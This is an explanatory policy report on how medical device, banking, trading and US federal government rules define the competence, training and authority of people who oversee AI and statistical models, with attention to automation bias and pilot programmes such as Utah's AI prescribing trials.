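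The manufacturer then reduces the risks, following an order of priority set in Annex I. It should first make the design safer, for instance with a clear "not analysed" message. Protective measures such as alarms come second, and warnings and training come last. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a confusing screen unchanged and just train users to read it. Manufacturers usually run small "formative" tests during development to find problems while they are still cheap to fix.

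The last step is a summative test, which the FDA calls "human factors validation". Representative users perform the critical tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. They receive the same training as real customers, and the FDA recommends a gap between training and test because people forget some of what they learn. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask participants what went wrong. The manufacturer traces each serious problem to its cause and decides whether to change the design, the instructions or the training.

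### What fifteen users can show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, so the chest software would need 30. IEC 62366-1 sets no number. The FDA's figure draws on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, who tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found only 55% of the known usability problems, while the worst group of 15 found 90%.

A test with 15 participants is large enough to expose common flaws in an interface but too small to estimate how often users fail. If a flaw affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of the 15 encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For a flaw that affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 14%. Even if all 15 participants perform a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The FDA therefore treats the analysis as qualitative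 and sets no pass mark.

The test validates the interface rather than the skill of individual users. When a participant makes a mistake, the manufacturer looks for the cause in the design and does not fail the participant. The radiologists who later use the software in a hospital did not take part in the test, and some of them may be less skilled than those who did. The user profile is still useful to the hospital, because if the manufacturer tested the software only with radiologists, the test is no evidence that emergency physicians can use it safely.

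A summative test is a performance test in that participants carry out tasks under observation. Whether it measures oversight depends on the tasks. If every marking in the test scans is correct, participants can succeed by agreeing with the software each time. To test oversight, the manufacturer would have to include false markings and tumours that the software missed, and treat noticing them as a critical task. Even then, the test would reveal little about habits that form over months, because participants use the software for perhaps an hour and know that someone is watching.

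IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to consider use errors, but not "abnormal use", which is a deliberate violation that no reasonable interface design could prevent. A radiologist who knowingly approves reports without opening the scans is probably engaging in abnormal use. One who gradually pays less attention to scans without markings has not deliberately violated anything, so the manufacturer should arguably treat her lapses as foreseeable use errors.

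### Medical devices under the AI Act

MDCG 2025-6 explains how the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act apply together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national device authorities, published this set of questions and answers with the European AI Board in June 2025. An AI-enabled device is high-risk under the Act if the AI is the device or a safety component of it, and if device law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Many devices in the lowest risk class need no such assessment, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to a higher class, so most clinical AI is high-risk.

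The document treats the two sets of rules as complementary and the device manufacturer as the provider under the AI Act. A manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documentation for both. Device law has no separate requirement for human oversight, so Article 14 adds one, but the manufacturer can meet much of it through its usability process. For example, it can build the means of rejecting a marking into the interface and test whether users recognise a wrong marking. The five abilities in Article 14(4) could serve as a list of tasks to test. Awareness of automation bias is the hardest to test, because observers can see whether a radiologist accepts a false marking but not whether she was aware of the risk.

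The AI Act makes more difference to hospitals than to manufacturers. A hospital that uses a high-risk device is a deployer, and Article 26(2) will require it to assign competent overseers, a duty that EU device law does not impose. A doctor in private practice may be both deployer and overseer, in which case she has to assess her own competence.

MDCG 2025-6 gives August 2027 as the date from which these obligations apply to medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the July 2026 amendment changed this to 2 August 2028. The amendment otherwise left the basic arrangement intact. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a proposal to move the device regulations to the Act's Annex I, Section B, which lists product laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly, but the final compromise did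 not adopt it. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted manufacturers to deal with a single set of rules under device law, and acknowledged in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had obtained an exemption and medical devices had not.

Machinery law will adopt Article 14 but not Article 26. If medical devices had been treated the same way, hospitals might not have had to assign competent overseers.

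### Independent review under FDA guidance

US device law has no equivalent of Article 26(2), but it does rely on clinicians' judgement. Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or advice about their patients. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device, partly because a professional can check its recommendations. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exclusion. The agency reissued the new guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

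Software has to meet four criteria to stay outside device regulation:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

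Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, so the FDA can regulate it, but that status alone does not bar clinicians from using it. All AI that reads scans fails the first criterion, however well it explains its findings, so the fourth matters most for software that works from patients' records.

The guidance lists what a developer should provide to meet the fourth criterion, but it allows other approaches. The software or its labelling should explain in plain language who the intended users and patients are, what information the software uses as input, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. It should describe the data and study results in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they apply to her patients. The output should also identify relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

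Two of the guidance's examples show how the criterion applies. In the first, software suggests treatments for kidney failure based on practice guidelines. It identifies the guidelines, explains how the patient's data match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A doctor can look up the guideline and disagree, so the software meets the criterion. In the second, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The developer does not adequately disclose which information from the patient's record the algorithm uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the result. The FDA (2026) concludes that a clinician can't independently review the basis of these suggestions, so the software is a device.

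The fourth criterion gives developers a commercial reason to explain their products, since doing so can help them avoid device regulation. But it also makes a product's status depend on an assumption that the clinician is competent. In all three of the FDA's detailed examples of software that qualifies, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. The guidance doesn't require anyone to check whether the doctors who buy the software have that time or training. It does say that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their approach works.

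This assumption is reasonable for the kidney software, because a kidney specialist should already know the guidelines, but it is weaker for a machine-learning model. A doctor may learn that the developer trained the model on a large and varied group of patients and tested it on another group, and still not know why it ranks one drug first for her patient. The FDA recommends that developers make clear how the logic applied to the individual patient, but a list of influential variables may not give the doctor a reason she can evaluate. The guidance mentions AI techniques only as one possible basis for recommendations, and the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

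### Urgent decisions

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of its advice. The FDA previously discussed urgency under the third criterion. Covington notes that the agency moved this restriction to the fourth without changing its overall approach.

The FDA bases its position partly on automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because nothing prompted them (errors of omission). According to the FDA, urgency makes the bias worse because users have too little time to consider other information.

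The guidance gives many examples but, as Covington points out, does not define "time-critical". The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking and blood tests, but the same software remains under its oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device. So is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from a patient's daily measurements, partly because the FDA considers the decision time-critical. The FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. These examples give no clear answer for software that predicts complications over the next two weeks.

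Urgency is a sensible reason for regulation, because an explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. But lack of time is only one cause of automation bias. A doctor with half an hour may still not check software that has been right for months. The fourth criterion is also of little use against errors of omission. A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, but when the software fails to flag a dangerous drug interaction, she has no recommendation to review.

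### The mammography personnel rules

US federal law does regulate one group of clinicians individually, those who interpret mammograms (breast X-rays). The rules stem from the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, and the current version is section 900.12 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Quality standards*). A physician needs a state licence and either certification by a suitable specialist board or at least three months of documented training in reading mammograms. The table shows the main additional requirements.

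| Stage | Requirement for the physician |
|---|---|
| Before reading independently | 60 hours of documented education in mammography, at least 15 of them in the previous three years |
| Before reading independently | 240 examinations read under direct supervision, normally within six months |
| Every 24 months | At least 960 examinations read |
| Every 36 months | At least 15 units of continuing education, including six for each type of mammography the physician uses |
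| Before using a new type of mammography | At least eight hours of training in it |

A physician who falls short of the requirements must stop reading independently until she has made up the deficit. If she has read too few examinations, for example, she must read 240 under direct supervision, or enough to bring her total to 960, whichever is less. Facilities must keep records of training and experience for their annual inspection. Two inspectors with the same records should nearly always reach the same verdict. They would be unlikely to agree as consistently on whether someone has the "necessary competence" that the AI Act requires.

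These requirements are nevertheless checked through records, so a physician can read 960 mammograms badly and still meet the requirement. When the FDA proposed them in the Federal Register (1996), it explained that it took this approach because there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms. It expected minimum training and experience to help make readings reliable and accurate.

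The auditing provisions in the same section come closer to measuring performance. Facilities must follow up positive mammograms and compare physicians' findings with biopsy results. They must analyse the figures for each physician separately at least once a year. Since 2024, these figures have included the cancer detection rate and the share of patients called back for more tests. The rules set no minimum score, but radiologists learn how their readings turned out, which few overseers of AI do.

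None of the requirements for physicians mentions AI. The closest seems to be the provision on new types of mammography, which requires eight hours of training when the technology changes. It most probably doesn't cover software that analyses the finished image, because the regulation defines a "mammographic modality" as a technology for radiography of the breast, such as three-dimensional mammography. A radiologist can therefore start to read with AI without any extra training under these rules. The American College of Radiology, which accredits mammography facilities, notes that the FDA allows some flexibility in the subjects that count as continuing education, so a course on AI might count, but physicians don't have to take one.

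The required reading volume is also a poor guide to skill in overseeing AI. Suppose five in every thousand women screened have cancer and the software misses one cancer in five. A radiologist who reads the minimum of 960 mammograms in two years will then see about five cancers, of which the software will have missed about one, so she gets very little practice in catching its misses. The rules also count an examination the same way whether she formed her own view first or looked at the software's markings straight away, although looking at the markings straight away may do less to maintain her own skill.

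The annual audit has a related limitation, because its figures describe the radiologist and the software together. If her detection rate rises after the facility introduces the software, the software may have found cancers she would have missed. The rise doesn't show whether she would notice a cancer the software missed. To find out, the facility would have to record her opinion before and after she saw the software's output, and compare both with the eventual diagnosis. The rules could fairly easily require this, because facilities already collect the diagnoses.

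### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

Utah is testing whether physicians can gradually stop reviewing an AI system's prescriptions. In October 2026, a pilot began in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system chooses from preapproved treatments on the basis of facial images and structured clinical data, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes. It offers only treatments that patients apply to the skin and doesn't cover severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027 and reduces physician review in three stages:

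| Stage | Number of patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A licensed physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | The system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day |
| 3 | No figure given | A physician reviews a sample afterwards, every week |

In the first stage, the physician must approve every prescription. From the second stage on, she can no longer prevent a wrong prescription and can only correct it later, when the patient may have started treatment. In the third, she never sees most of the prescriptions. A mistake in treating mild acne probably has modest consequences, but other Utah pilots cover prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three newest pilots could also eventually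 provide care without human review.

Utah makes this possible by relaxing its usual licensing rules through a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is also a party. The agreement grants 12 months of "regulatory mitigation", a relaxation of specific state rules. The company must have the technical expertise to use the system responsibly and is fully responsible for monitoring it. Its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by the state, and federal law still applies.

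In a similar pilot, Legion's system renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and physicians review fewer of its decisions once it meets set agreement rates. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a licensed physician to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The physician and the system must agree in more than 98% of these cases, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, physicians check a random sample each month.

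These thresholds are easy to test, but agreement rates don't show whether physicians catch errors. A physician who approves everything produces perfect agreement, so automation bias makes the system look safer and leads to reduced physician review sooner. Utah could guard against this by having physicians decide some cases before they see the system's answer, or by planting a few wrong prescriptions among the 250. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show whether they catch errors either.

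The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses the state's physicians, has objected to such arrangements. In April it wrote to the state's AI office about an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as the law firm Hooper Lundy recounts in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state has since approved further pilots.

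State officials can't waive federal device law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's article whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot. The FDA's guidance makes it hard to argue that the system is excluded from the definition of a device as decision support. The system analyses pictures of patients' skin, and the FDA counts any image that software processes for a medical purpose as a medical image. In the second and third stages, it also issues prescriptions without first recommending them to a professional, so nobody can review the basis of its decision before the patient receives the prescription.

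## What financial rules require of people who challenge models

Banks relied on statistical models for lending long before most other organisations used AI. Their regulators look for competence mainly in the specialists who validate a model, and much less in the loan officer who acts on its scores. Three US federal agencies set out this approach in joint guidance in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. They are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

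### Why the reviewers examine the model

Many errors in a credit model are invisible in single cases. Suppose a model gives a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default, and the true chance is 3%. A loan officer with 100 of these borrowers should expect three defaults where the model predicted two. But even if the model were right, she would see three or more defaults about one time in three, purely by chance. An analyst with data on 50,000 such loans would see about 1,500 defaults where the model predicted 1,000, which is far too many to put down to chance. (Defaults cluster in recessions, so the analyst would also have to rule out a general downturn.)

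A flaw in a model also affects every decision the model informs, so it makes sense to look for flaws before the model is used for its first loan. Checking early suits regulators whose main concern is the health of the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Its examples include financial losses and errors in the bank's accounts.

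The guidance has an obvious gap, because it contains little on the competence of the person who handles individual loan files beyond a remark that users benefit from understanding a model's limitations. Only that person could notice that the model misread one applicant's payslip. A validator who studies 50,000 loans may discover that the model understates risk, but will not notice such an error. A European bank that scores individuals with a high-risk AI system will need competent people in both jobs, because Article 26(2) of the AI Act will apply to the overseer whatever the bank does about validation.

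### Effective challenge in the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to change it. The agencies said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

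A reviewer needs an incentive to look for faults. A developer who validates her own model has to report her own mistakes, and a trader whose bonus depends on the model has a reason to want it approved. The agencies therefore wanted validators who generally had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. They also suggested that banks tie validators' pay and performance appraisals to the quality of their reviews. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but the agencies called independence "not an end in itself" and proposed to judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation work, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically.

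Under the guidance, competence meant technical knowledge, modelling skills and considerable familiarity with the business that used the model. A good statistician who knows nothing about farming might approve a model of farm loans without asking whether its data include a bad harvest. The guidance did not specify a degree, a certificate or a number of years' experience.

Influence came from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management. Validators needed the authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person they reported to needed enough standing to get problems fixed in good time. A bank could cite titles, ranks and reporting lines as evidence of influence, or cases in which it had changed a model because of a validation. Such cases are better evidence because they show that validators have used their authority successfully,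 although a bank with very good models would have few of them.

JPMorgan's trading losses of about $6 billion in 2012 illustrate why the agencies required more than competence. The bank's investment office had adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the reported risk of its positions. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two rates where the modeller had meant to use their average. The investment office had pressed for quick approval, and more training in statistics would not have relieved that pressure. The task force found some evidence that the pressure led the reviewers to hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws.

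### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance keeps the term "effective challenge" but describes the people who provide it in a single sentence. They need "appropriate expertise", "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
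| Expertise | Technical knowledge, modelling skills, familiarity with the business | Technical knowledge and modelling expertise |
| Independence | Validators generally separate from development and use, with no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Pay | A link to the quality of validation | No provision |
| Influence | Explicit authority, stature, support from senior management | Organisational standing and influence |
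| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |

The agencies also write that the quality of validation "depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The consultancy KPMG sees this as a shift away from rigid organisational design. The agencies had already proposed in 2011 to judge independence by its results, so the change is smaller than it looks. But a bank whose validators report to the head of lending will now find it easier to argue that they are independent enough.

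The omission of pay from the 2026 text may matter more. Examiners could use the 2011 guidance to ask how a bank rewarded its validators, and so judge whether they had any reason to be frank. The 2026 text mentions misaligned incentives between developers and validators only as an example of a conflict of interest that clear roles should address.

The requirement for authority remains more intact. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, advises banks to judge their validators by expertise, objectivity, stature and "the ability to force timely remediation". The guidance itself defines no minimum level of standing, and a validator without a formal veto could have enough influence if senior managers listen to her.

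Banks also have more freedom over timing. If the business need is urgent, they can use a model before validation is complete, provided they pay more attention to its limitations and set suitable controls. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* suggests that firms may still choose to keep annual reviews for their most material models.

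The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can also matter to smaller banks with unusually complex models. It does not cover simple arithmetic or fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that automatically refuses anyone who has moved house in the past year may therefore not count as a "model", even though it is crude and unfair.

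### What examiners can still do

The 2026 guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. The agencies adopted this policy for guidance in general in 2021. In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. They can order a bank to stop such practices, impose fines in some circumstances, and in extreme cases end its deposit insurance.

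Since then, two of the three agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have narrowed that power with a joint rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that a practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and also causes or threatens serious harm. It must either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

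The rule also limits "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners use to make a bank correct a problem. Suppose a bank appoints validators who do not understand its machine-learning models. If those models price most of its mortgages, an examiner can probably issue such a finding, because material losses are reasonably foreseeable. If the models only help sort customer complaints, the examiner can make an informal "supervisory observation", which leaves any improvement to the bank. A lending model that rejects creditworthy applicants may cost the bank little, so an examiner would normally need a violation of law, such as unlawful discrimination, to issue a finding.

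Opponents of the rule had argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this was inconsistent with their supervisory experience. They want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. But weak validation could plausibly lead to later losses, because a bad credit model may look good until the economy worsens. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop their recent limits on supervisory criticism, citing risks from AI.

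### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, out of the 2026 guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. It therefore calls for effective challenge of a machine-learning model that calculates a loan applicant's default risk, but not of a language model that reads the same application and recommends a refusal. A bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for generative and agentic tools. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI for themselves.

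The OCC said in the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that a joint request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". It repeated the plan in May, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes. The request has most likely not appeared, since neither OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026), which run to 4 December, nor its *2026 bulletins* (2026) include it. A request for comments in September was about third-party risk, a separate subject.

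Examiners have already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

The OCC issued its own framework for examiners, called "Super Intelligence", on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) now uses that term for ordinary AI as well as for its future potential. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems and bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, so a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may need closer oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This test is more sensible than the one in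 the April guidance, which excludes fixed rules however much damage they can do.

The framework also brings overseers of individual outputs into bank supervision. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a "human in the loop", who reviews single decisions, and a "human on the loop", an operator with "authority and practical ability to intervene". Its description of these roles includes no qualification or training for either person, and the framework sets no requirements for banks.

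### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian regulators also rely on independent review, but they have not excluded generative AI. The main texts are supervisory statement SS1/23 from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, and Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI).

| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
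|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Issued 17 April 2026 | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and similar firms with approval to use their own models for capital requirements | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Senior responsibility | Clear roles, but no particular post | A named senior manager | Senior management |
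| Generative AI | Outside the scope | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Legal force | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectations | Supervisory expectations |

The PRA expects validators to have suitable skills, independence from the developers and enough standing to challenge them effectively. It also expects board members to understand what the bank's most important models can do, where they stop being reliable and what would happen if they performed badly. This is demanding for a director with no technical background, and the PRA does not prescribe a test of whether a director has met the expectation.

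A bank must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk management framework. Under the UK's senior managers regime, the regulator approves each senior manager and can penalise them if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The manager therefore has a personal reason to hire competent validators and to act on their findings. SS1/23 is not itself binding, but serious weaknesses in model risk management may breach the PRA's binding rules on risk management and control.

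Britain's SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model that summarises a borrower's accounts can fall within it. The final guideline from Canada's regulator, OSFI, expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition. OSFI published it in September 2025, and a narrower 2017 version applies to deposit-taking institutions until it takes effect. The new guideline calls for proper resources and effective reporting structures, with people from several disciplines involved in managing model risk. It does not list qualifications and has no close equivalent of Britain's individually approved manager. OSFI's guidelines are not legislation, but failing to follow them can count against an institution in its supervisory assessment.

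### Staff knowledge in EU algorithmic trading

Rules for algorithmic trading are more specific about the people involved. A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first one, so a firm cannot rely on a person to approve each order. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, instead requires investment firms to employ enough staff with the skills to manage their algorithms. These employees need sufficient technical knowledge of four subjects:

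- the firm's trading systems and algorithms
- how to monitor and test them
- the trading strategies that the firm carries out through them
- the firm's legal obligations

Article 3 requires the firm to specify the necessary skills, keep them up to date through continuous training and evaluate them regularly. New employees may acquire the skills after joining. Training must suit each person's experience and responsibilities, and people who submit orders must receive training on the order systems and market abuse.

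The regulation also requires risk and compliance staff to know enough about algorithmic trading to do their jobs, to be able to follow up automatic alerts, and to have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for trading. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. They must also have direct access to the "kill functionality", which cancels outstanding orders, or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

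These duties are binding and much more precise than the AI Act's "necessary competence, training and authority". An inspector can ask for the firm's list of skills and its latest evaluation of each employee, and a firm that has neither is plainly in breach. However, the firm writes the list and chooses how to evaluate people, so an undemanding firm could formally comply with a short list and generous evaluations unless the regulator is prepared to dispute whether they are sufficient.

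### The American examination for algorithm designers

The United States requires an external examination. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for brokerage firms, announced the requirement in Regulatory Notice 16-21, and it took effect on 30 January 2017. Employees must register as securities traders and pass the Series 57 examination if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and certain related securities, or if they supervise or direct this work from day to day. A programmer who only writes code to someone else's design need not register.

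FINRA was concerned that people could build a trading strategy without knowing the rules it had to obey. An algorithm might, for example, trade with itself and create a false impression of demand, or fail to mark short sales correctly. A designer who knows the rules can prevent these problems, whereas a supervisor may discover them only after thousands of trades.

In the format introduced in October 2018, the Series 57 examination has 50 scored multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%. Forty-one questions cover trading activities, including market rules and prohibited conduct, and nine cover records, trade reporting and settlement. Candidates must also pass a general examination on the securities industry. Traders who enter orders by hand also take the Series 57.

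The test therefore does not cover the algorithm. Candidates do not have to explain how their strategy works, find a fault in its code or show that they can stop it. They could pass without knowing anything about the system they will work on, and a firm can replace the algorithm without anyone having to retake the test.

The failure of Knight Capital's trading system in August 2012 shows how much this leaves out. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which reactivated an old function. The firm lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error, but nobody acted on them, and a good knowledge of market rules would not have helped anyone understand them.

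FINRA's requirement also leaves out some of the people whose work most resembles an overseer's. If a firm buys a ready-made algorithm and does not significantly modify it, the employee who monitors its performance does not have to register under this rule or take the examination.

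## What government-use and procurement rules require

Governments can set competence requirements without regulating anyone else, because they employ the people who use their AI systems and choose which products to buy. A benefits agency can forbid its caseworkers to act on a system's outputs until they have suitable training. It can also require the supplier by contract to explain the system to the caseworkers, or refuse to buy a product until the supplier names a qualified person who has reviewed its safety. The US federal government and Canada mainly set conditions on their own use of AI. Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England asks for a named clinician.

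### Operators of high-impact AI in US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf, set the main US conditions in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. M-25-21 applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to AI in national security systems. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, hiring federal employees and detecting benefit fraud.

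An agency that uses high-impact AI must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI". Operators should be able to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Their training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general AI course is not enough. Article 26(2) of the AI Act probably implies this but does not state it.

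The memorandum does not define "operator". The caseworker who confirms fraud flags is presumably one, since she interprets the system's output and acts on it. Her manager is harder to classify. He never opens the system, but he countersigns the flags she clears and has more influence over whether she can correct an error.

"Assessment" could be the most useful word in the provision. OMB covers testing of the system elsewhere, so the word probably means that agencies must assess the operators themselves, which the AI Act does not require. But OMB does not describe the assessment or set a pass mark, so an agency could use anything from a ten-question quiz to a test of whether operators catch planted errors.

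A separate provision calls for human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. OMB accepts that a person can't always approve an action in advance, because some automatic safety mechanisms must react immediately. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision should have access to a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". OMB sets no competence requirement for the reviewer.

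The memorandum also counts an update as a "significant modification" if it changes the system's impact and makes earlier training misleading to users or overseers. Agencies must plan to reassess the system after such a change. They don't expressly have to retrain the operators, but an agency could hardly call the operators' training sufficient if it had become misleading.

### Who decides what is sufficient

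Each agency decides how much training is sufficient and how often to repeat it, and its chief AI officer oversees compliance. OMB sets more exact requirements for this officer than for the operators. In large agencies, the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent, and in smaller ones a post of at least Grade 14 on the federal pay scale. An existing official can take on the role only if they have "significant expertise in AI".

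Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must also complete an impact assessment. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, among other things, but it need not cover the operators' training. A reviewer may raise training, but could also check every required item without learning who will operate the system.

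OMB can ask an agency to show how it has implemented the rules, but the memorandum creates no rights for people outside government. A claimant who loses her benefits because an untrained caseworker confirmed an AI system's mistaken flag would have to rely on some other law.

### Discontinuation, waivers and pilots

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the minimum practices for high-impact uses, and an agency must "safely discontinue" any such use that does not comply. For a public body, having to stop a use can be more serious than a fine, which moves money from one part of government to another. However, the agency itself normally judges whether its training was sufficient, and so whether it has to stop.

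The chief AI officer can waive a requirement, including operator training, for a specific application if the officer concludes in writing, after a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Training seems likely to increase overall risk only if it delays a system that protects people. An agency could more easily argue that training would impede its work, for example if a hurricane had left it with thousands of urgent claims. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver with the reasons.

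Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let affected people opt in and out where possible. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months. Utah's acne-prescribing pilot, by comparison, has an end date and a set number of patients for its first two stages.

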